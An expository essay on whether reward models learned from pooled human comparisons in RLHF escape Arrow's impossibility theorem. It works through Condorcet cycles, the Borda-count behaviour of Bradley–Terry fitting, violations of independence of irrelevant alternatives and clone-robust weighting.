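# Does learning an aggregate from data escape Arrow's impossibility theorem?

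## Arrow's theorem and how a reward is learned from comparisons

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into a collective decision. The economist Kenneth Arrow published it in 1950. It shows that when people each rank three or more options, no rule for combining their rankings into one group ranking can meet all of a short list of conditions, each of which seems reasonable on its own. The theorem shaped welfare economics and voting theory. It is now also relevant to machine learning, because AI developers collect judgements from many people and fit a single score to them. Some writers hold that the theorem does not apply to a score learned this way. Testing that claim requires an exact statement of the theorem and an account of how the score is learned.

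### The theorem

Arrow's theorem concerns a fixed list of options and a fixed, finite group of people. Each person ranks the options from best to worst, and ties are allowed. A ranking is complete, meaning that it compares any two options, and transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A *profile* is a list of everyone's rankings. A *social welfare function* is a rule that takes a profile and returns one ranking for the whole group. Arrow allowed the rule to use only the order in which people put the options, because he thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. Amartya Sen later extended the framework to utilities.

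Majority voting on each pair of options, the natural first attempt at combining rankings, fails on a set of rankings that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Kim ranks three options A, B, C. Lee ranks them B, C, A, and Max ranks them C, A, B. Kim and Max prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Kim and Lee prefer B to C, so B beats C. Transitivity would then require A to beat C, but Lee and Max prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, called a Condorcet cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

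Condorcet and his successors studied the properties of particular voting rules. Arrow instead wrote down properties that a rule ought to have and asked which rules had all of them. His original list differs a little from the modern one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out as five conditions.

*Unrestricted domain* means that the rule must give an answer for every logically possible profile. Three options can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so three people can produce 13³, or 2,197, profiles, including Condorcet's. *Social ordering* means that the answer must always be a complete and transitive ranking. Majority voting violates this condition on the profile above. *Unanimity* means that if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too. A rule that always listed the options alphabetically would violate it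 whenever Kim, Lee and Max all preferred B to A. *Non-dictatorship* means that there is no one person whose strict preferences the group ranking follows in every profile. Arrow needed this condition because the rule "copy Kim's ranking" satisfies all the others.

The remaining condition is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA, and most of the later argument turns on it. Under IIA, the group ranking of two options may depend only on how the individuals rank those two. Checking it takes two profiles:

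| | First profile | Second profile | Preferred out of A and C, in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | A, B, C | B, A, C | A |
| Lee | B, C, A | C, A, B | C |
| Max | C, A, B | B, C, A | C |

Each voter ranks A and C in the same order in both profiles, although opinions about B change a good deal. IIA therefore requires the group ranking of A and C to stay the same. Majority voting meets this requirement, since C beats A by two votes to one in each profile. The Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option that a voter places below it, violates IIA. In the first profile, A, B and C tie with three points each. In the second, C has three points and A has two, so C moves ahead of A.

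IIA is easily confused with the requirement that adding or removing a candidate should not reorder the rest, partly because Arrow motivated IIA with examples of removing a candidate. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, he imagined an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have submitted their rankings, and argued that the result should be the one those rankings give once the dead candidate's name is removed. He then gave an example in which two voters rank four candidates x, y, z, w and a third ranks them z, w, x, y, with four points for first place down to one for last. Candidate x wins with ten points to eight for z. If y, whom all three voters rank below x, is removed and the votes are recounted with three points for first place down to one for last, x and z tie on seven.

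In Arrow's example, the list of options changes while everyone's preferences stay the same. IIA instead applies when preferences vary and the options stay fixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the example therefore appears not to illustrate his condition, and scholars have disagreed since the 1970s about whether he confused it with another one. The difference matters for learned scores because the set of responses that people compare changes from one dataset to the next. If a score shifts when new responses are added, that shift is not by itself a violation of IIA.

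Arrow's theorem is that, if there are at least three options, no social welfare function satisfies unrestricted domain, social ordering, unanimity, IIA and non-dictatorship together.

The conflict between Arrow's conditions is easiest to see with two people, the case he worked through in 1950. Suppose that Kim prefers A to B, Lee prefers B to A, and the group ranking puts A above B. By IIA, it must then do so whenever Kim and Lee have these preferences between A and B, wherever they rank C. Now suppose that Kim ranks the options A, B, C and Lee ranks them B, C, A. The group ranking puts A above B, as before, and B above C, because both people prefer B to C. By transitivity, it also puts A above C. But Lee prefers C to A, so the group ranking again matches Kim's preference rather than Lee's, and by IIA it must do so whenever they disagree in this way about A and C. Repeating the step with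 other rankings shows that the group ranking must match Kim's preference on every pair of options, which makes Kim a dictator.

The only remaining option is for the group to call every dispute a tie, and that fails too. Suppose Kim ranks A, B, C and Lee ranks C, A, B. Both prefer A to B, so the group does too. They disagree about B and C, so the group ties those two, and transitivity then puts A above C. But Kim and Lee also disagree about A and C, so the group should have tied that pair. Much of this argument depends on IIA, which makes the group's verdict on a pair in one profile hold in every profile where each person ranks that pair the same way. Transitivity then extends the verdict to other pairs.

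*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) gives a short proof for larger groups. It first shows that if every voter ranks some option B either first or last, then under Arrow's conditions the group must also rank B first or last, even if the voters are evenly split. The proof then starts with every voter ranking B last and has them move it to first one at a time. At some point, one voter's switch moves B from last to first in the group's ranking, and the proof shows that this voter is a dictator.

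Arrow's theorem concerns how a rule behaves across all profiles, so it does not imply that any particular group's rankings are impossible to combine; on many profiles majority voting produces a perfectly good ordering. Arrow also described his conditions as value judgements, which anyone may question. The usual response in voting theory is to weaken IIA. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, call this the general lesson for rules that work from rankings, and they give an example in which three such rules choose different winners. Of 23 voters, four rank the options A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. The Borda count puts C first. Instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, puts A first. Ranked pairs,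 which here breaks the majority cycle at its narrowest margin, puts B first. Weakening IIA therefore removes the contradiction but does not settle which option ought to win.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large collection of it, and then adjust how the model behaves. They often do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Conitzer and colleagues described in 2024 as the primary strategy at leading companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. People can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write down what makes it good, so developers show an annotator a prompt and two responses, and the annotator picks the better one. When annotators rank more than two responses, developers often split the ranking into pairs.

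All these choices go into one pool. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), represents each entry as a triple $(x, y^+, y^-)$: a prompt, the response that an annotator preferred, and the response that the annotator turned down. The triple doesn't identify the annotator, so when two entries contradict each other, we can't tell whether they came from two people with opposite views or from one person on different days.

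The next step is to fit a *reward model*, a function $r$ that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. It is usually a neural network, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. To connect scores with choices, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P_x(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ on prompt $x$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in score into a number between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, a response that leads by one point wins about 73 per cent of comparisons, and one that leads by two points wins about 88 per cent. The probabilities depend only on differences in score, so adding ten to every score would not change them.

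Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make the following sum, the Bradley–Terry loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}} \log\Big(1 + e^{-\left(r_\theta(x,y^+)\,-\,r_\theta(x,y^-)\right)}\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the pool of comparisons, and $r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)$ is the amount by which the reward model scores the preferred response above the rejected one. Each comparison adds a penalty that shrinks as this gap grows. The penalty is about 0.13 if the preferred response leads by two points, 0.69 if the two scores are equal, and 2.13 if the preferred response trails by two points. Minimising the total penalty is the same as finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula.

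Suppose that 100 annotators compare the same two responses and 70 of them choose $y$. Seventy terms of the sum push the score of $y$ up relative to the score of the other response, and thirty push it down. If the scores can vary freely, these effects balance when $\sigma$ of the gap equals 0.7, which puts $y$ about 0.85 points ahead.

Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Write $\pi$ for the model in training, which assigns a probability to each possible response, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ for the model as it stood before this stage. The standard objective is

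$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that $\pi$ produces. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old probabilities. The constant $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes towards high reward. In the ideal solution, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$. In the 70–30 example, suppose the two responses were equally likely before training. When $\beta$ is 1, the trained model produces $y$ over the other response by 7 to 3, which matches the annotators' split. When $\beta$ is 5, the ratio is about 69 to 1, so the preference of the 30% minority almost disappears. Halpern and colleagues point out that this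 stage can also magnify aggregation errors that looked minor when the reward model was fitted.

Some methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, for instance, adjusts the language model directly from the comparison data. It uses the same kind of pooled choices, so the question about aggregation applies to it too.

The Bradley–Terry formula attributes disagreement between annotators to random error in how each one perceives a response's true score. Conitzer and colleagues write that RLHF methods assume a ground-truth reward function which human preferences reflect, up to noise. On this account annotators are interchangeable, and the thirty who rejected $y$ misjudged it. This view is sensible when the question is which of two answers gets a sum right, and Halpern and colleagues accept that the methods have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. It is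 much less sensible when the prompt is about euthanasia. Seventy people with one settled conviction and thirty with the opposite one produce the same hundred entries as a hundred people who share a view and sometimes make mistakes. The loss and the fitted gap of 0.85 are the same in both cases, but when the convictions are settled, fitting the reward weighs one group of people against another, whether or not anyone intended it.

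This can turn a cycle into a three-way tie, as in Condorcet's example. Let A, B and C now be three responses to one prompt, and let Kim, Lee and Max each compare every pair. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To reproduce those shares, A would have to score about 0.69 points above B, B the same amount above C, and C the same amount above A, which is impossible. If the reward model can give each response any score, the loss is smallest when all three scores are equal, and the fitted model then predicts an even split on every pair.

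A reward model gives each response a numerical score, so its ranking cannot contain a cycle and is complete and transitive, as Arrow requires. In an idealised setting with unlimited data and unrestricted scores, this ranking matches that of the Borda count, a result that Halpern and colleagues trace through decades of earlier work. Reward modelling still differs from Arrow's set-up. No annotator ranks every response, because the possible responses are effectively endless and the comparisons cover only a few of them. The reward model has to extend its scores to prompts, responses and people absent from the data, and its developers usually don't think of the loss function they chose as a way to settle disputes. Is the fitted score nevertheless a collective ranking of the kind that Arrow's theorem rules out?

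## The argument that learning sidesteps the theorem

People who think a learned score escapes Arrow's theorem usually argue that a theorem constrains only the cases that meet its assumptions, and that learning a score from preference data breaks one of Arrow's assumptions. They conclude that the theorem places no limit on a learned score. The argument has five versions because people disagree about which assumption learning breaks.

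### Five versions of the argument

The oldest version appeals to strength of preference. Arrow's rules use only rankings, so a rule that also uses the strength of people's preferences falls outside his framework. Luke Muehlhauser made this case on the forum LessWrong as lukeprog (2011), in *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He was discussing a proposal to give a powerful AI the goals on which people's values would converge after idealised reflection. He expected that some values would not converge and that the AI would have to combine them. He wanted the combination to have no dictator, to give the same decision in the same circumstances, to respect unanimous preferences and to satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. On his reading, Arrow's theorem permits this only if preferences are cardinal, carrying information such as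 "A is 2.3 times better than B". He wrote that the brain does encode preferences cardinally, and that they have a natural unit, "action potentials per second", the rate at which neurons fire.

Even if the neuroscience is right, the conclusion does not follow from Arrow's theorem. The theorem covers rules that use only rankings, and it leaves open whether a rule that uses more information can meet the same conditions. Muehlhauser also described independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) as stability when a new option appears. That is a different condition from IIA, though Arrow's example of the dead candidate suggests it. Reward models face a more basic difficulty, because an annotator's choice records which response won but not by how much.

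Another version of the argument holds that learned scores put everyone on one scale. Kim may strongly prefer A to B and Lee B to A, but a rule can compare the strength of their preferences only if it has a common unit for both. Wei Dai raised this problem in a comment on Muehlhauser's post. He pointed out that many different utility functions describe the same person's preferences equally well, and he thought it "morally indefensible" to aggregate with whichever one a person's brain happens to use. Another commenter, roystgnr, imagined a person who rewires their own brain to multiply every utility by 100. That person would make the same choices as before but count for far more in any sum. Muehlhauser replied to Wei Dai that he did not know how to solve the problem and that it went beyond his post.

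Eliezer Yudkowsky put the common-scale version of the argument in its simplest form when, in response to *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), an anonymous reply to Muehlhauser, he asked what would go wrong if one just added up everyone's utility functions, "ignoring scaling". In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) wrote that Arrow's theorem results from constraints that "may not apply to AI systems". He named two: that nobody can compare different people's preferences, and that a voting system needs incentive compatibility, so that nobody gains by misreporting. Incentive compatibility belongs to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a separate result about when voters can manipulate an election, and is not one of Arrow's conditions. Eckersley's remark about comparing people's preferences is more relevant, but a reward model's single scale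 measures responses, and the comparisons it is trained on contain no information that would place two annotators' gains on that scale.

Another argument is that unrestricted domain covers every possible profile, whereas training uses one dataset, which may contain no Condorcet cycle. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of research on training voting rules and auctions as neural networks, An and Du (2026) object that classical guarantees cover the worst case, ignore how real preferences are distributed, and can rule out mechanisms that work well on realistic data. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, add that developers can influence the data by deciding which comparisons to collect and how to sample them. None of these researchers claims that Arrow's theorem therefore stops applying, and how much protection one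 dataset offers depends on the pattern of disagreement in it.

A more modest version of the argument concedes that the learned rule breaks Arrow's conditions on some profiles but holds that it seldom does. The best evidence for this comes from Hornischer and Terzopoulou's *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024), in which they trained neural networks solely to satisfy such conditions. The networks found new voting rules that differed substantially from existing ones and often did better. But Hornischer and Terzopoulou also found that networks that imitated a voting rule's results very accurately often failed the core conditions of voting theory, and that training them on examples chosen to illustrate a condition did not help. An and Du note that a rule's failures may be rare or common depending on how preferences are distributed, so a claim that failures are rare means little unless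 it specifies which profiles to count.

The last version of the argument is that Arrow's theorem concerns rules for combining preferences, and the developers chose no such rule because they only minimised a prediction error. This version appears mostly in its critics' writing. An and Du mention designers who mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences and end up using the Borda count. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) criticises current RLHF systems because they "sidestep this impossibility by simply averaging preferences" and treat disagreement as noise. Still, an engineer who has never heard of Arrow could sincerely say that no voting took place.

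### Logical and substantive escape

"Escape" can mean two things in these arguments. A rule makes a *logical escape* if at least one of the theorem's conditions or assumptions fails for it, so the theorem's conclusion does not follow. It makes a *substantive escape* if it combines conflicting preferences without making any choice that a reasonable person could contest.

Every rule without a dictator escapes Arrow's theorem in the logical sense. Arrow proved that his five conditions cannot all hold together, so a rule that satisfies non-dictatorship must fail at least one of the other four. Majority voting fails social ordering, and the Borda count fails IIA. A rule that lists the options alphabetically fails unanimity. It escapes the theorem as completely as any neural network does, but it would be a poor way to settle a disagreement about euthanasia.

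Gârbacea nearly draws the same distinction. She accepts that the theorem's formal conditions do not transfer directly, since Arrow dealt with rankings of discrete options and RLHF fits continuous rewards to probabilities, but she insists that no way of aggregating diverse preferences is neutral between values. In her example, 60 per cent of annotators prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer answers with careful caveats. A model trained on the average becomes direct and serves the 40 per cent badly.

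Her example involves only two options, so majority voting satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, yet the 40 per cent still lose out. A rule could therefore meet all the conditions and still make a choice that people have good reason to contest, such as letting a bare majority decide everyone's answers. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) reach a similar conclusion from moral philosophy in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. Some designers hope to avoid taking sides in ethics by letting the AI follow society's combined views. Baum and Slavkovik answer that combining views cannot replace the weighing of moral considerations but "merely relocates it", often out of sight.

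*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem directly to RLHF. In its model, each annotator ranks a set of conversations, and an aggregation function turns these rankings into a collective preference. Arrow's theorem then holds by construction, so if the function satisfies unanimity, IIA and transitivity, one annotator is a dictator. Mishra concludes that there is no unique voting rule for training an AI through RLHF that treats every annotator equally.

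That claim is stronger than the theorem supports. The Borda count treats all voters equally, and so does the Bradley–Terry loss when everyone compares the same pairs. The theorem shows only that each of these rules fails some other condition. Mishra notes in a footnote that non-dictatorship is a weak constraint, since a process in which two people held all the power would satisfy it and still be undemocratic. His practical proposal does not depend on the overstated claim. He wants each developer to publish its voting rule in the model card, a document describing the model, because different rules can turn the same preferences into different models.

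Mishra's stronger claim, that RLHF cannot align an AI with everybody, relies on Amartya Sen's theorem about individual rights. Sen's condition of minimal liberalism requires that at least two people each have the final say over some pair of options that concerns only them, such as the colour of their own walls. He proved that no rule defined for every profile can satisfy both this condition and unanimity. Mishra's example of such a private matter is a user's own definition of harmful language. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons escapes Sen's theorem as easily as it escapes Arrow's, because it gives no single annotator the final say over any pair.

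In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) argue that established results in social choice need adjustment before they apply to RLHF, because the two settings differ in several ways. They also deny that Arrow's theorem makes public input hopeless, since which conditions are desirable depends on the decision being made. Conitzer and colleagues also use the theorem as a guide to design. In their view, a rule that works from rankings must weaken IIA to prevent anyone from being a dictator or holding a veto, and the designer can then choose among many rules, each with its own advantages and drawbacks.

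### Retraining on different labels

Only one of the five versions, the claim that nobody chose a rule, denies that there is anything for the theorem to constrain. If that claim were correct, it would be pointless to ask which of Arrow's conditions a reward model fails.

Eckersley considered the same claim about another family of theorems. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has shown that no complete ranking of possible populations, which may differ in size and in how well off people are, can satisfy every ethical intuition on a short list. Eckersley argued that letting an AI learn its objective from human feedback, instead of writing the objective down, does not avoid this result if the trained network outputs a utility function or a complete ranking. The problem then persists at every stage of training, because the theorem applies to any such ranking, wherever it came from.

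That reply does not carry over unchanged to Arrow's theorem. Arrhenius's theorem constrains a single ranking, so anyone can check a trained model against it, whereas Arrow's constrains a procedure, and its conditions mostly compare what the procedure does on different profiles. One reward model, with one set of scores, cannot violate IIA by itself. A defender of the no-rule version can therefore accept that the scores form a complete ranking and still maintain that no procedure lies behind them for Arrow's conditions to apply to.

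A thought experiment supplies the procedure. Suppose that a developer has trained a reward model on $N$ comparisons. Keep the network's architecture, the loss function and the training settings exactly as they were. Keep the same prompts and responses, and show each annotator the same pairs. Now change only the labels, so that some annotators pick the other response, and train again. The result is a new set of scores. There are $2^N$ ways to label the comparisons, and the developer could in principle run the training on each of them. The procedure therefore defines a function

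$$F : \{0,1\}^N \to \mathcal{R},$$

where each string of zeros and ones records who chose what, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions that the network can represent. $F$ takes people's expressed preferences and returns a collective score, so it is an aggregation rule.

This argument holds whatever the developer intended, and even if nobody ever does the other training runs. Similarly, a country that inherited its electoral system without debate still has a rule for turning votes into seats, even if it holds only one election. The developer's claim that no voting took place can mean at most that nobody thought about $F$.

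Hollender and Kraiczy build this function into their definitions. Their voting rule takes one set of comparisons from each voter and returns a reward function, and a "loss-based voting rule" returns the reward function with the lowest total loss. Dai and Fleisig instead define a "preference modeling voting rule" as a function from a response to a score, which is the reward model itself. Arrow's conditions apply to an electoral system, so they don't apply to the reward model, which corresponds to the outcome of an election.

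If the learning procedure is a rule, changing part of the procedure should change the rule, and there is evidence that it does. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents a family of loss functions for reward learning and proves that, for a whole population's preferences, the scores that minimise each loss correspond to a different classical voting rule. A developer who replaces one of these losses with another therefore changes the voting rule, whatever the reason for the replacement. Other parts of the procedure also influence the rule. An and Du describe earlier experiments in which ordinary neural networks, trained to predict election winners, often behaved like simple scoring rules, notably the Borda count, even when they had been trained on the results of other rules. An and Du attribute this to the way the researchers encoded the ballots and to the dynamics of training.

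### Unbounded responses, sparse labels and random seeds

The function $F$ is an aggregation rule in a broad sense, but Arrow's theorem concerns rules that take complete rankings of a list of options. Dai and Fleisig set out the main differences between voting and reward modelling, which this table condenses:

| | Voting | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed, finite list | An infinite space of prompts and responses, of which annotators see samples |
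| Input | A fixed set of voters, who often rank every option | Annotators who may not represent the public and who each compare a few pairs |
| Output | One winner or a few | A score for any response, including ones that nobody has judged |
| Test of success | Conditions on the rule, or the benefit people get from the outcome | Accuracy, or the quality of the resulting behaviour, across all prompts and responses |

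The difference in output is smaller than it looks, since the output in Arrow's framework is also a full ranking rather than a single winner. Having infinitely many possible responses doesn't avoid the theorem either, because three options are enough for it to apply. If we vary only the labels on any three responses that annotators have compared, and keep every other label fixed, retraining gives a function from people's preferences among those three to a ranking of them.

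Sparse labels matter more, because each annotator compares only a handful of pairs, while Arrow's theorem requires whole rankings. But if each annotator has a full ranking and answers according to it, the rankings determine the labels and the labels determine the scores, even if nobody collects the full rankings. Together, these two steps form a social welfare function in Arrow's sense. This function fails Arrow's unanimity condition because some pairs are never compared. Suppose that no annotator compares A with B, and that everyone ranks A immediately above B. If everyone swaps the two, no label changes, because each person still ranks A and B the same way against every other response. The scores therefore stay the same, and the collective ranking cannot match the unanimous preference both before and after the swap. More labels would fix this failure, and it is not evidence about whether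 conflicting preferences can be combined.

Generalisation to unseen responses is the most substantial difference. Dai and Fleisig say that learning a reward involves both extending a given set of preferences to new responses and deciding how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. In their view, RLHF research has concentrated almost entirely on extending preferences, which is reasonable only if evaluators do not meaningfully disagree. Training a network does both at once, so when annotators disagree about responses in the dataset, the way training settles their disagreement also affects the scores of responses that none of them has seen.

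Suppose the network ranks A above B although nobody judged either response, so the ranking comes entirely from labels on other responses. If different labels on those responses would reverse it, the collective ranking of A and B can change while every person's view of A and B stays the same, which violates IIA. A system that generalises thus departs from Arrow's conditions by design. The departure is harmless if people's choices about other responses reliably reveal what they think of A and B. Dai and Fleisig make an assumption of this kind by giving each voter fixed preferences over features of a text, which determine how much the voter likes any response. Whether real annotators are this predictable is an empirical question.

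Some of Arrow's conditions also need rewording when a rule must cover unseen responses. Dai and Fleisig restate unanimity with a margin $\varepsilon$. If every member of the population, including people nobody surveyed, prefers one response to another by more than $\varepsilon$, the first must score more than $\varepsilon$ higher. Hollender and Kraiczy also extend unanimity to comparisons absent from the training data. On this point Dai and Fleisig are right that the classical results need adjustment, because a proof that a rule satisfies unanimity on the observed comparisons does not show that it will do so on new ones.

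Training also involves chance. A random seed typically sets the network's initial weights and the order of the training data, so two runs on identical labels can produce different scores. $F$ is then a random function, and the labels determine only the probability of each possible set of scores. A commenter on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, jacobt, noted that Arrow's theorem does not hold for procedures that use chance. This is logically correct, because the theorem assumes a deterministic procedure, and Muehlhauser's list of criteria included determinism for that reason.

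Yet each seed gives an ordinary function from labels to scores, and Arrow's theorem applies to that function. If the function satisfied unrestricted domain, social ordering, unanimity and IIA for every seed, it would have a dictator for every seed. Training would then amount to drawing an annotator at random and copying that person's ranking, much like random ballot, a voting system jacobt mentions in which a randomly drawn voter decides the outcome. But the random seed in machine learning changes where the optimisation starts, and the loss still adds up everybody's comparisons. For any seed that does not make one annotator a dictator, at least one of those four conditions must fail.

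Randomness could instead be part of the design. Conitzer and colleagues cite a large literature on voting rules that return probabilities rather than a single winner. They suggest that on a controversial question it may be fairer for a language model to vary its answer, because any one answer leaves out considerations that matter to one side. A developer who did this would choose how often the model gives each side's answer, and people could contest that choice too.

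### Three responses that everyone compares

Most of these complications disappear if everyone compares every pair in a small, fixed set of responses. Hollender and Kraiczy single out this arrangement as a natural special case of their model. It also rules out missing data as an excuse, because the labels contain each person's whole ranking.

Suppose Kim, Lee and Max each compare all three pairs of responses A, B and C to one prompt, giving nine labels. Each person can rank the responses in six ways without ties, so there are 6³, or 216, profiles (combinations of the three people's rankings), and each produces a different dataset. Arrow's theorem also holds for rankings without ties. Suppose also that the reward model can assign any score to each response, and that we fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry loss.

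This needs a small fix before it counts as a rule for every profile. If all three people rank A first, no set of scores is best, because the loss keeps falling as A's score rises. In practice, training stops at some point. A tidier solution is to add a slight penalty for large scores. Every profile then has exactly one best set of scores, and the random seed has no influence as long as training runs until it finds that set. The penalty doesn't change the ranking, because a response still scores higher than another exactly when it wins more comparisons.

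With this repair, the fitted scores meet four of Arrow's conditions. They exist for all 216 profiles, and they always yield a complete and transitive ranking. If all three people prefer one response to another, it wins more comparisons and scores higher. Nobody is a dictator, since two people who agree can outvote the third. For example, if Kim ranks the responses A, B, C while Lee and Max both rank them B, A, C, then B wins five comparisons and A wins four. By Arrow's theorem, the remaining condition, IIA, must fail somewhere among the 216 profiles.

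Retraining the reward model on the two profiles that illustrated IIA earlier shows that it violates IIA. On Condorcet's rankings, all three responses receive the same score. In the second profile, Kim switches to B, A, C; Lee to C, A, B; and Max to B, C, A. Five of the nine labels change, all involving B. After retraining, B scores about 0.47 points above C, and C about 0.47 points above A. C now ranks above A, although Kim, Lee and Max each made the same choice between A and C as before.

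## Which of Arrow's conditions a learned rule gives up

C moved above A because the Bradley–Terry loss fits each response's average success against all the others, including B. Other training objectives combine the same labels differently, but most of them also violate IIA. Some reward models can also violate unanimity, and one family of methods does not produce a collective ranking.

### Why the Bradley–Terry fit ranks by Borda score

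With unlimited data and unrestricted scores, the fitted ranking matches the Borda count, and the proof takes only a few steps. Write $P(y \succ z)$ for the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$ on one prompt, and $D(z)$ for the probability that response $z$ turns up when the developer draws a response for comparison. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y}\sum_{z} D(y)\,D(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

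At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score must be zero. Every pair enters the sum twice, once with $y$ as the winner and once with $y$ as the loser, and adding the two contributions gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\sum_{z} D(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big].$$

The bracket is the difference between the share that the model predicts and the share that people actually gave. Setting the derivative to zero at the best scores $r^*$ gives

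$$\sum_{z} D(z)\,P(y \succ z) \;=\; \sum_{z} D(z)\,\sigma\big(r^*(y)-r^*(z)\big).$$

The left-hand side is the Borda score of $y$, its average win rate against a randomly drawn response, with a response matched against itself counted as a tie. The right-hand side is the model's prediction of that average, and it rises whenever $r^*(y)$ rises. The fitted scores therefore rank responses in the same order as the Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for RLHF.

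The equation makes the model match each response's average win rate, but not its win rate against any particular response, so IIA fails. The first profile below is from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025). Five people rank three colours, red (R), green (G) and blue (B). Two rank them R, G, B and three rank them B, R, G. In the second profile, those three people swap R and G.

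| | Two people | Three people | R | B | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | R, G, B | B, R, G | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Second profile | R, G, B | B, G, R | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The last three columns give the Borda totals. R leads B by seven to six in the first profile and trails it by four to six in the second, although each of the five people ranks R and B in the same order in both. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores gives the same reversal, with R about 0.31 points above B in the first profile and about 0.54 points below it in the second.

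In the first profile, the fitted model predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer R to B, when only 40 per cent do. R beats G by five votes to none and B beats G by only three to two, so R has the higher average vote share across its two comparisons. The model's scores have to reflect that average, even if the model then predicts the wrong majority between R and B. B loses even though three of the five people rank it first and it beats both R and G in majority votes. An option that beats every other option in a majority vote is called a Condorcet winner, and the Borda count does not always put it first.

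Halpern and colleagues say the rule favours breadth of acceptability over depth of support. In the first profile, nobody ranks R last, whereas two people rank B last. Critics of the Borda count object that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. The preference for acceptable responses carries over to the language model, because the ideal solution of the second training stage raises the probability of the responses with the highest Borda scores by the largest factor.

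A Bradley–Terry model does satisfy a different condition that is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). This condition comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's 1959 theory of individual choice, and it requires that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whichever other options are available. Once the scores are fixed, the odds of R over B are $e^{r(R)-r(B)}$, which depends on no other score. With the scores from the first profile, the odds are about 1.36 to 1 whether or not G is available. Luce's axiom concerns changes in the available options while the scores stay fixed, whereas Arrow's condition concerns how the scores differ between profiles. A developer who reports that the Bradley–Terry model satisfies IIA may be right about Luce's axiom, but the fitting procedure still violates Arrow's condition.

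### Which responses are in the pool

The Borda score includes $D$, the probability that each response turns up for comparison. $D$ depends on which responses the developer sampled and kept, not on people's preferences. Language models often produce many versions of one answer that differ only in wording or order.

Condorcet's example shows how much these versions can matter. Kim, Lee and Max rank A, B and C in a cycle, so all three responses have the same Borda score. Suppose we add C′, a paraphrase of C, and people split evenly between the two wordings but otherwise treat them identically. B beats C two thirds of the time, so it now has two favourable comparisons instead of one. A loses to C two thirds of the time, so it now has two unfavourable ones. Averaged over its three rivals, B wins 56 per cent of comparisons, C wins 50 per cent and A wins 44 per cent, so adding the paraphrase has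 turned the tie into the ranking B, C, A.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia et al., 2025) turns this worry into a formal requirement. If a new response is close enough to an existing one, the two should receive nearly equal scores, and adding the new response should barely change any other score. The paper proves that the standard fit fails this requirement, even with a penalty on large scores, and proposes weighting responses by how distinctive they are. A response's weight is the probability that it is the nearest response in the pool to a point drawn at random from the space of possible responses. Two paraphrases therefore split roughly the weight that one would have had alone. In the example, giving C and C′ half a weight each restores the three-way tie. The paper also compares neural networks trained with the standard and weighted objectives, and finds that near-copies changed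 the output of the standard one significantly more.

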